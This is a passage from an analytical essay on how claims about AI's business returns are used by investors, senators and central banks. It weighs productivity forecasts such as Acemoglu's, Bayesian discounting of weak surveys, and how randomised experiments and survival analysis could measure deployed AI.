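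The executives' forecasts are a better test because they have dates. The finance executives expected AI to add about 1.8 per cent to productivity in 2026, and researchers could check this with a repeat survey early next year. The four-country survey teams planned to repeat their questions twice a year from 2026. Executives also forecast the next three years in each new survey, so they could keep predicting gains that are always three years away. But the survey in the winter of 2028–29 will cover the three years for which they predicted a 1.4 per cent gain. If the average is still about 0.3 per cent, that forecast will have been wrong, even if larger gains arrive in the 2030s.

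## What investors, officials and forecasters concluded

People can cite a statistic without relying on it. A columnist might open with the 95 per cent figure because it is striking, then make a case that would be just as strong without it. Showing that the figure influenced someone is harder than showing that they cited it, because it requires either an admission that it changed their mind or an argument that fails without it. In August 2025, traders said the NANDA report had helped to push down technology shares. Since then, investors, officials and forecasters have mostly argued from spending, debt, revenue and their own data, and few appear to have relied on the well-known failure and adoption figures.

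### Investors

In late 2025, the quarterly of a capital-markets trade body, ICMA (2025), carried an article describing an MIT study of 300 generative AI projects, "of which 95% experienced zero return". This conflates two figures from the study by Challapally and colleagues, in which 95 per cent was a share of organisations and 300 was the number of public initiatives reviewed. The mistake hardly matters to the article, because the writer found people's reactions to the study more revealing than its findings.

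In Bank of America's regular survey of fund managers, conducted on 7–13 November 2025, respondents said for the first time in two decades that companies were overinvesting. Fortune (2025) attributed this mainly to the pace of AI spending and how companies were financing it. Some managers may also have had the NANDA report in mind, but an answer of "overinvesting" doesn't show the reason for it.

By February 2026 about 35 per cent of the managers thought companies were overinvesting, a record, according to Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026). They were cutting their holdings of technology shares, yet they were more optimistic overall than at any time since June 2021. The two views are compatible, because a manager can think that a software company spends too much on data centres and still want to own the chipmaker that receives the money.

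Lenders have less to gain from a boom than shareholders do, since the most they can get back is their loan with interest. Bloomberg's *‘AI Bubble’ Becomes Credit’s Biggest Scare, BofA Survey Shows* (2026) reports that 23 per cent of investors in high-grade company debt named an AI bubble as their greatest concern, up from 9 per cent in December. That month Bank of America's strategists warned that the promised economic boom might not arrive, and predicted an "AI air pocket" later in the year. Alongside the prediction, Fortune (2026) reported signs of strain in debt markets, where the largest data-centre builders were paying their highest premium over safe bonds in three years.

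The fund-manager survey also produced a weak statistic. In June 2026, *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers* (Dew 2026) reported that the perceived risk of an AI bubble had risen by more than 400 per cent in two months. A 400 per cent rise is a fivefold increase, which could be from 2 to 10 per cent or from 15 to 75. The managers showed little alarm in how they invested. They had raised the share of their money in cash only from 3.9 to 4.1 per cent, and *Why fund managers are still bullish* (Baxter 2026), which drew on the same survey, described them as "steadfastly bullish".

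Technology companies kept spending on AI throughout. In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Senate Democrats wrote in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that AI companies had spent $400 billion on data centres and equipment in 2025 and taken in perhaps $60 billion in revenue. A month later the four biggest US technology companies forecast total spending of about $650 billion for 2026. Revenue also grew quickly, and in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $100 billion a year by July.

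These numbers aren't directly comparable. The $650 billion is the total capital spending of four companies, including some that has nothing to do with AI, and the $100 billion is *annualised*, meaning that it is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company whose monthly revenue climbs steadily from $5 billion in January to $10 billion in December ends the year with annualised revenue of $120 billion, although it has earned only about $90 billion. But the direction is clear, and anyone who concluded in August 2025 that disappointed customers would soon stop paying for AI was wrong about the following year.

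Investors who worried that AI companies were spending too much may still be right. An analyst cited in the senators' letter estimated that the industry needed revenue of $320 billion to $480 billion to break even on its 2025 investment. By late November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was describing repeated swings in expectations of AI companies' earnings and uncertainty about how much of the investment would turn into earnings.

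### Officials

The senators' letter contains the clearest official use of the 95 per cent figure. The senators wanted the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, to investigate the AI industry's debts. They argued that AI companies must earn enough to repay what they borrow and are far from doing so. Their first piece of evidence was that "MIT researchers" had found no measurable business returns at 95 per cent of companies. The footnote cites an Axios news story about nervous investors, not the NANDA report.

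The 95 per cent figure doesn't fit the senators' argument well, because it describes customers' results, not AI companies' revenue. In the next sentence of the letter, the senators make their point directly by comparing $60 billion of revenue with $400 billion of spending, so their case would have been about as strong without the figure. They weakened it more by comparing one year of OpenAI's revenue, $20 billion, with the $500 billion cost of Stargate, a building programme that runs for several years.

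Warren's later campaign didn't depend on the 95 per cent figure either. In June 2026 she and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a law that would make a Treasury research office collect data on how much banks, insurers and funds have at stake in AI companies. The announcement, Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), cites opaque debt and circular deals as reasons for the law and doesn't mention the figure. In November 2025 Rep. Foster's office (2025) had asked the same council to review AI's risks, citing infrastructure spending that might reach trillions of dollars.

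Campaigners continue to spread the figure among lawmakers. A footnote in the AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse*, a policy guide on data centres, cites Estrada's *Fortune* article, which gives the wrong sample sizes, alongside a consultancy's report and a newspaper story on technology companies' spending.

Central bankers worried about adoption without quoting a failure rate. Six weeks after the figure became famous, members of the Bank of England's financial policy committee listed "disappointing AI capability/adoption progress" among the things that could bring down share prices, along with more competition and shortages of power or data (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025*, 2025). They cited no survey of companies for this, and their argument didn't require one because it depended on how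 high share prices already were. If share prices assume rapid adoption, investors can lose money even if adoption is merely average.

Later that month Bank of England staff published *All chips in!* (2025), an analysis of what a fall in AI shares would do. They calculated that 30 heavily AI-dependent companies made up 44 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, up from 26 per cent in late 2022. They cited the wide range of economists' productivity estimates as evidence that AI's economic effect was uncertain. They also acknowledged that share prices could prove too low if AI turned out as its most optimistic developers expected.

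To show how news can move AI shares, the staff used the Chinese company DeepSeek's announcement of a new reasoning model in January 2025, rather than the share price falls that August. The announcement had a clear date and an obvious link to demand for chips, and the staff could compare AI shares with the Dow Jones index, which was less exposed to AI.

The 95 per cent figure can't have shaped the best-known government plans for promoting AI either. The EU, British and American action plans that the bank's staff mention all appeared before Estrada's article. Officials do use adoption rates, which need the same care as failure rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, gives US usage as 18 per cent in the information sector and 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. In the spring after the report appeared, the Census Bureau's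 rate for the information sector was about 40 per cent. Most of that gap probably comes from the report's older data and the old Census question, so an official who compared the two numbers would see a boom that was partly due to the change in the question's wording.

Some officials now collect the data they need. The European Central Bank added questions on AI to its regular survey of euro area firms for the last quarter of 2025 (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026, *Adopting and investing in AI*). The bank asked firms whether they used AI, why, and what they planned to invest in it by the end of 2026.

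### How adoption enters a growth forecast

The best-known cautious forecast of AI's effect on growth comes from Daron Acemoglu, one of the two MIT economists who raised concerns about the Toner-Rodgers paper. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI would change within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu built up the first number in two steps. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their value. He then assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. For the saving, he averaged experiments with early AI tools and got 27 per cent of labour costs. Since labour makes up only a little over half of what these tasks cost, the total saving is about 14.4 per cent. The economy's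 productivity therefore rises by

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. (The measure is *total factor productivity*, output relative to labour and capital combined.) He thought that even this might be too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and gave 0.53 per cent as a more realistic limit.

The 23 per cent adoption assumption comes from a study of when computer vision would be cheaper than paying people to do visual tasks, not from a survey of companies. Raising or lowering it changes the forecast proportionally.

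| Share of the affected tasks for which companies adopt AI | Share of all tasks | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.14% |
| 23% (Acemoglu's assumption) | 4.6% | 0.66% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 20% | 2.9% |

The NANDA report's 5 per cent is the share of organisations that had a marked success by mid-2025. It is not an estimate of the share of tasks for which companies will use AI by the mid-2030s, so it does not justify using the first row.

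The last row matters more for the dispute between economists. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) but read the evidence on each input differently. Their median estimate was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 7 per cent over a decade, ten times Acemoglu's result. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with Acemoglu's forecast at the bottom of that range. With Acemoglu's other inputs, even complete adoption gives only 2.9 per cent over the decade. Optimists must therefore also believe that AI can do more tasks or save more on each, which adoption surveys cannot establish.

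Acemoglu's estimates of which tasks AI could affect and how much it would save are based on AI models from about 2023, and AI has since become far more capable. His formula also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it would leave out a new drug that AI helped to discover. However, savings found in experiments may shrink in ordinary workplaces. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that labour surveys and official records show modest effects compared with experiments, and suggests that companies need time to reorganise. If so, forecasters who use experimental savings in the formula will overstate the early gains, although their ten-year forecasts may still be right.

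### The case for slow diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest argument that the reorganisation will take decades in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy (*diffusion*) as separate processes. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it must still check it for rare errors, satisfy regulators, decide who is liable and retrain its doctors. A better model doesn't speed up the hospital's decision-making.

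Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. They benefited more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline adoption rates. A survey had found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They published the essay four months before the 95 per cent figure spread, so they did not base their argument on it.

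A common reply is that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Anthropic reports that 40 per cent of US employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and that AI reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet about five. Anthropic sells AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar comparison from national surveys of working-age adults. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because AI is easier to try than early computers were. In the 1980s a household had to buy an expensive machine to count as a computer user, whereas a person with a phone can try a chatbot in a minute. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of these figures, because their claim is about how deeply organisations use AI, not how many people have tried it.

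The stronger argument for rapid diffusion is that AI may remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies such as the electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people who expect rapid diffusion think very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment. An insurer's claims system, for example, might take engineers six months to install because they have to connect it to old databases and write rules for unusual claims. A capable agent might do this within a week by reading the database manuals, writing the connecting software and learning how to handle unusual claims from the claims handlers' corrections.

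The agent could not grant itself the regulator's approval or take the blame for a wrongly refused claim. So the disagreement is about how much of the delay is technical work that AI can do, and how much is permission, trust and responsibility, which people have to supply. The mix will differ between industries. A hospital can't let an agent make changes in its operating theatre as quickly as a software company can let one change its website.

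Some forecasters also think AI could transform the world before it spreads very far. If a few AI companies automate their own research, their models could improve very quickly while most insurers are still running pilot projects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because they expect AI to need long real-world use to learn much of what matters. Company adoption rates can't show who is right, because the disagreement is about what happens inside a handful of laboratories.

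Current data fit both the faster and the slower view. People have taken up AI unusually fast, but national productivity has barely responded. That could mean that diffusion is slow, or that AI is at the bottom of a J-curve, with the gains still to come. Evidence that companies need less and less time to get from a pilot to production would favour the faster view, since that is what should happen if better models really remove obstacles.

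### Forecasts against events

Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened in a review in October 2026. He concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. *Superforecasters* (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the public were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

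| Subject | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | Not yet known |
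| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters, including Todd | No | No |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

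Todd scored his own forecasts, and someone who had argued for rapid progress might selectively remember the ones that make it look underrated. But he reported forecasts that were too high as well as ones that were too low. He reasonably thinks his revenue forecast may prove too high, since revenue would have to more than double between July and December to reach it.

Other assessments found smaller errors. Epoch AI, a research group, checked forecasts of how AI would score on five tests in 2025, and the median forecast was close on four. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the best result was 40.7. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test, AI beat the median forecast by 20 points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace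 they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75. These results are compatible with Todd's, because *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than most forecasts, so AI could fall short of it and still improve faster than the superforecasters expected.

The table shows that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and sales, but most were right that the wider economy would look much the same. So far, it would have been wrong to infer an economic boom from AI's test scores, or to infer from the largely unchanged economy that AI had stalled.

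### What revenue can show

Revenue has an advantage over every survey in this debate because it records what customers paid, whereas an executive can tell an interviewer that AI is transforming the company without spending anything. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue to the evidence they use to predict when AI will replace human programmers at the leading AI company. They prefer to extrapolate from how much AI already speeds up those programmers. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.4 times as fast, the gain is 0.4. Two doublings would raise the gain to 1.6, making them 2.6 times as fast.

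Revenue shows what customers are willing to pay, but not whether they profit from what they buy. The insurer pays $200,000 a year for its claims system, and the seller records the same revenue whether the system saves the insurer $500,000 or nothing. If the insurer renews the contract three times, it presumably thinks the system is worth the money, so renewals are better evidence than first purchases. Even then the insurer may be wrong, since few companies measure the effect.

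A company can also be right to keep paying for AI that doesn't increase its profit. Suppose every insurer buys the same system and saves $500,000 a year. Competition may force them all to cut premiums until the net saving goes to policyholders. No insurer would earn more, but any insurer that cancelled would have higher costs than its rivals and lose customers. AI vendors' revenue would be high and lasting, most executives would truthfully report no effect on earnings, and the public would still be better off.

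Revenue can also overstate demand. A startup with no profitable business can add to an AI company's revenue by spending its investors' money on AI. The ECB warned in November 2026 that *circular financing*, in which companies fund their own customers, makes underlying demand hard to gauge. In one of the senators' examples, the chipmaker Nvidia owns a large stake in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also promised that until 2032 it will pay for any CoreWeave capacity that other customers don't buy. Such deals distort sales of chips and computing power more than the sale of a chatbot subscription to an insurer.

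Total revenue is not a good measure of AI use at the typical company either. Ramp's economist estimates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If so, sales could double because a few software companies spend far more, while the average insurer spends the same as last year. Revenue also doesn't capture much of the benefit to users. If a subscription saves an accountant five hours a week, it may still add only $20 a month to revenue.

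### How far one survey should move a belief

The NANDA report is weak evidence, but ignoring it completely would be wrong, since its interviews contain some information. *Bayes' rule* gives a way to decide how much weight the report deserves. It multiplies the odds a person gave one view over another before seeing the report by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is under the first view than under the second.

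Suppose a person gives even odds to slow and fast progress in AI. As an invented assumption, 95 per cent of firms would fail to gain from AI if progress were slow, and 85 per cent if it were fast. A sound random sample of 52 firms then finds 50 failures and two successes. The likelihood ratio is

(0.95⁵⁰ × 0.05²) ÷ (0.85⁵⁰ × 0.15²) ≈ 29

so the survey favours slow progress by about 29 to 1. The person's belief in slow progress should rise from 50 per cent to 29 ÷ 30, or 97 per cent.

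That calculation treats the survey as sound. Suppose there is only a one-in-five chance that it is informative. Otherwise the result reflects the choice of firms or the definition of failure, and such a survey would produce 50 failures in 52 about 10 per cent of the time, however fast AI was progressing. An informative survey would produce exactly that result 25.5 per cent of the time under slow progress and 0.9 per cent under fast progress. The overall probabilities are

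slow: 0.2 × 25.5% + 0.8 × 10% ≈ 13.1%

fast: 0.2 × 0.9% + 0.8 × 10% ≈ 8.2%

and the ratio between them is only about 1.6. Belief in slow progress should rise from 50 to 62 per cent.

| Chance that the survey is informative | Likelihood ratio | Belief in slow progress, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 97% |
| 50% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 62% |

Even a fifty-fifty doubt about the method removes most of the survey's force.

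Repetition can undo the discount if the person unknowingly counts the same survey more than once. If they read about it in five articles and treat each as a new study with a ratio of 1.6, the ratios multiply to more than 10 and their belief in slow progress rises to 91 per cent. It should stay at 62 per cent, because all five articles describe the same 52 interviews.

The weakest part of the example is the assumption that fast progress means fewer failures. Fast progress could lead to more failures, because companies would try more things and a tool they chose in January may be obsolete by June. If 95 per cent of firms would fail whether progress was fast or slow, even a perfect survey would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind about the speed of progress. The survey would still help a manager decide whether to start a pilot.

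### The cost of being wrong

A government that wrongly expects slow change may not have enough training places when people lose their jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain only a limited number of displaced workers at once. When companies adopt AI faster, more people lose their jobs in the same few years, the queue for retraining grows, and some give up looking for work. In the model, shortening the transition by 70 per cent raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good from 8 to 26 per cent, even though AI eventually automates just as many jobs.

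Faster adoption also brings AI's benefits sooner. In Levy Yeyati's model, these benefits offset the harm only if full adoption raises labour productivity by a further 7.2 per cent, or 12 per cent if only market output counts. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions about retraining, but the mechanism suggests that governments should build training capacity before they need it.

In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England warned that AI agents had become more sophisticated, that recent incidents had shown how hard they are to control, and that cyber risks to the financial system were growing as a result. A bank supervisor who had taken the 95 per cent figure as proof that AI was stalling would have been unlikely to anticipate these risks.

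Overinvestment causes damage through debt. Bank of England staff cited a forecast that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, of which builders would raise $1.5 trillion from outside sources. If demand disappoints, the senators expect companies like CoreWeave to get into trouble first, because they have borrowed heavily and have no other business to fall back on. Their lenders include private funds, which borrow from banks and invest for pension schemes. NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report* describes a draft report in which US Treasury analysts reached a similar view and warned of effects that would spread from AI companies to big banks, hedge funds and private lenders.

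The assets might not keep their value either. AI companies expect chips to stay useful for up to six years, but many observers think they will become outdated sooner, so a data centre that stands half empty until 2031 may have little useful computing capacity left to sell. After the dotcom bubble burst, falling business investment helped to cause a mild recession. AI investment was already an unusually large part of US growth in the first half of 2025.

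The two mistakes do different amounts of harm, so a person doesn't need to be sure which future is more likely before acting. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on retraining now, which would prevent $10 billion of harm if change is fast and achieve nothing if it is slow. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of fast change is above 10 per cent. An official who accepted the invented survey without discounting it would put that chance at 3 per cent and do nothing, while one who discounted it properly would put it at 38 per cent and spend the money.

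A survey that makes AI look better than it is can mislead a lender in the same way. Suppose a fund would earn $10 million on a data-centre loan if demand is strong and lose $50 million if it is weak. It should lend only if the chance of strong demand is above 83 per cent. If the fund started at even odds and fully trusted a seller's survey that favoured strong demand by 29 to 1, it would put that chance at 97 per cent and lend. If the survey had only a one-in-five chance of being informative, the chance of strong demand would again be 62 per cent, and the fund should refuse because it would lose about $13 million per loan on average.

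## What a sound measurement of deployed AI would require

None of the quoted failure rates for AI projects comes from a study that followed a random sample of them from beginning to end. Such a study could show how many projects last and how much they achieve, two questions that headlines tend to merge. To count the projects that last, researchers need a complete list of projects and enough time to see what becomes of each. They also need to estimate what would have happened without the AI if they want to measure how much the projects achieve.

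### A list made at the start

Because there is no register of AI projects, researchers could draw companies at random from a business register, as the Census Bureau does, and ask each to record every AI project in the week it begins. Each entry would state what the AI is supposed to do, the tool, the budget and the start date. A list made as projects start would include short experiments that nobody would mention in an interview a year later.

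The researchers also have to define a single deployment before they start listing them. They might define it as one tool doing one job. An insurer that uses the same language model for claims and for marketing would then have two deployments, and three chatbots on one website would count as three. Other definitions would work too, if applied consistently. The denominator is then every deployment on the list, and a manager can't shrink it later by reclassifying a failed project as an experiment.

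The number of deployments needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95 per cent confidence, a simple random sample needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

deployments. If about 20 per cent of deployments succeed and the researchers want to be within 5 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. Being within 2 points would take more than 1,500.

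Deployments in the same company share managers and computer systems, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and five from one company are less informative than five from different companies. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of deployments per company and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With five per company and a correlation of 0.2, the required sample rises from 246 deployments to 443, drawn from about 89 companies. Comparing banks with manufacturers would take a sample of roughly that size in each industry.

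### Pilots that are still running

Companies would start projects at different times, so when the researchers first reported results, they would have observed some projects for much longer than others. If half of 100 pilots began a year before the rest, the researchers would have an extra year of observations for that half.

| | Watched for 18 months | Watched for 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 50 | 50 |
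| In production by month 6 | 5 | 5 |
| In production between months 6 and 18 | 15 | not yet known |

Of the 100 pilots, 25 have reached production. This raw rate of 25 per cent counts 45 recent pilots as failures, even though they have had only six months to succeed.

*Survival analysis*, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this by counting each pilot only for as long as someone watched it. In the first six months, 10 of the 100 pilots reach production, so 90 per cent are still waiting. The 45 recent ones then drop out of the calculation. Of the 45 older pilots still waiting, 15 reach production by month 18 and 30, or two-thirds, don't. The share still waiting after 18 months is therefore

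0.90 × 0.667 = 0.60

and the estimated share in production is 40 per cent. The older group alone gives the same answer, 20 out of 50, because both groups did equally well in the first six months. Survival analysis is more useful when start dates are scattered over a year or two and there are no neat groups to compare.

The estimate assumes that the recent pilots will do as well as the older ones did. The 40 per cent figure is too low if newer AI tools are easier to install, and too high if companies tried their best ideas first.

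The researchers should record abandonment as a separate outcome, with the reason and the money spent by then. Suppose companies had dropped 15 of the older pilots at month 6. An analyst who removed those pilots from the calculation from then on, as if observation had merely ended, would find 15 successes among the 30 left and estimate that 55 per cent of pilots reach production. The correct figure is still 40 per cent, because a pilot that a company has dropped can no longer reach production.

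### Comparing offices with and without the tool

A tool can reach production without being useful. Before installing the claims system, the insurer's managers should write down what would count as success. They might count it as a success if, after 12 months, handlers using the system settle at least two more claims a day than handlers without it, with no rise in complaints. Without a criterion set in advance, a manager whose handlers got no faster could cite their higher morale as success.

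Some researchers already work this way. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers *pre-registered* the experiment, filing their plan before they had results. They randomly assigned 776 professionals to work on real product problems with or without AI, either alone or with a colleague. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. The experiment tested performance on product ideas, so it doesn't show whether AI would raise Procter & Gamble's sales.

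The managers also need several months of records from before the system arrived, as a baseline, and a group without the system to compare with afterwards. If the insurer has six claims offices, it can draw lots to decide which two start in January, which two in May and which two in September. From January until September, the offices with the system face the same storms and the same economy as those still waiting for it. Every office eventually gets the system, and the lottery stops managers from giving it to the keenest offices first.

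A staggered rollout like this stops providing a comparison once the last office has started, and many effects take longer than nine months to appear. The NANDA report's six-month limit could miss a large firm's returns altogether, and even a year may show only the disruption. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) associates the early stages of adoption with profitability 1 to 3 per cent below that of non-adopters, and deep adoption with profitability about 6 per cent above it. It finds no significant link with revenue per employee. This is weak evidence that AI caused the gains, because firms that were already doing well may have gone further with AI, and deep adoption had reached only 5.7 per cent by 2025. But it is a good reason to follow companies for two years and see whether profitability at the same ones first falls and then rises. For a fair comparison over that period, the insurer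 would have to leave at least one randomly chosen office without the system for the full two years, which managers who believe in the system will resist.

Costs also look different over two years. The claims system costs $200,000 a year in fees and saves $500,000, a return of 150 per cent. But if staff also spent 3,500 hours in the first year connecting it to old databases, learning to use it and checking its drafts, at $60 an hour, that would add $210,000 to the first year's costs.

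| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Staff time | $210,000 | none | $210,000 |
| Savings | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Net gain | $90,000 | $300,000 | $390,000 |
| Return on investment | 22% | 150% | 64% |

A company that ignored staff time would report a 150 per cent return every year. One that counted staff time but stopped measuring after 12 months would report 22 per cent and might cancel a system that was about to pay well.

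### Experiments with workers

In the best-known staggered rollout, which predates ChatGPT, a software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies while they chatted with customers. Because the company introduced it in stages, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet. Among about 5,000 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by around 15 per cent. Newer agents gained most, and the most skilled gained little. The company decided who went first, so the result is a little less reliable than if the order had been random. Problems resolved per hour also measures output, not profit.

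*Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites that study as evidence that AI raises support workers' output, and adds a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The experiment showed that service speed and customer ratings could improve while the share of problems resolved barely changed. The average gains could also hide worse service from the agents who had previously performed best. The assistant would have passed a test based only on ratings, but might have failed one based only on resolved problems. A company should therefore choose several measures in advance, including whether customers' problems are resolved.

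Experiments can also show how inaccurate people's own impressions are. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own projects. The researchers randomly decided whether each task could be done with AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

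These were skilled people judging their own recent work. Executives who estimate AI's effect on a whole company over three years have a much harder job, and nobody checks their estimates against measurements. But the 19 per cent figure is out of date, because it describes AI tools from the first half of 2025. It was imprecise even then, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

METR (2026), the research group behind the trial, began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten programmers who had taken part before, tasks now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Among the 47 new recruits, they took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR concluded that AI probably sped these programmers up, but that its data were only very weak evidence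 of how much.

METR's later experiment did not work because programmers had become too reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one participant did none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some programmers too. Even in the original trial, a participant admitted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* to holding back important or daunting tasks.

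An experiment can miss most of AI's effect if participants hold back tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25 per cent. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI would speed up, only one of the six remaining tasks benefits from AI, and the measured saving is about 8 per cent.

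METR published its data, so others could test how much this mattered. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of about 6 per cent and finds effects between 5 and 25 per cent, depending on the task and the programmer. With assumptions that deliberately favour AI, its combined estimate is 20 per cent. These estimates don't settle the matter, but nobody could do a similar reanalysis with the NANDA interviews.

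People can also save a lot of time without producing much more value. In another study, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who builds an internal tool in one day instead of three has worked three times as fast, even if colleagues hardly use it. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

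### An experiment with companies

Individual workers' gains may not show up in their company's results, so the ideal experiment would randomise whole companies. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) came closest, with 515 fast-growing startups. Every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also received case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

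The startups that received the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the others. They wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment than the others, and no more staff.

The experiment is much better evidence than a survey of executives, because the case studies went to randomly chosen startups. But both groups had AI, so the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use AI rather than of having it. The case studies also covered teams and business models, so some of the extra revenue may have come from better business ideas that would have helped a startup without any AI.

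Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the factor of 1.9 may be a poor guide to a typical startup's gain. In a hypothetical comparison group of 100 startups, 90 earn $1,000 each and ten earn $20,000 each, for an average of $2,900. In the other group of 100, 90 also earn $1,000 each, but the other ten earn $46,100 each. The average there is $5,510, or 1.9 times as much, although nine in ten startups gained nothing.

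The programme lasted ten weeks. In that time, one startup went from no revenue to $40,000 and four customers, which is impressive for a new company but would be too small to notice in the accounts of the insurer with $200 million in revenue. Established companies also have old software, regulators and long-serving staff to deal with. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with such companies, over a much longer period, before anyone could apply the result to them.

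### What usage logs can show

Companies that sell AI already hold detailed records of its use, which cost far less to analyse than an experiment costs to run and don't depend on people's memory. In November 2026 OpenAI used its own logs to measure how often AI agents completed tasks that its researchers had given them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention in October completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

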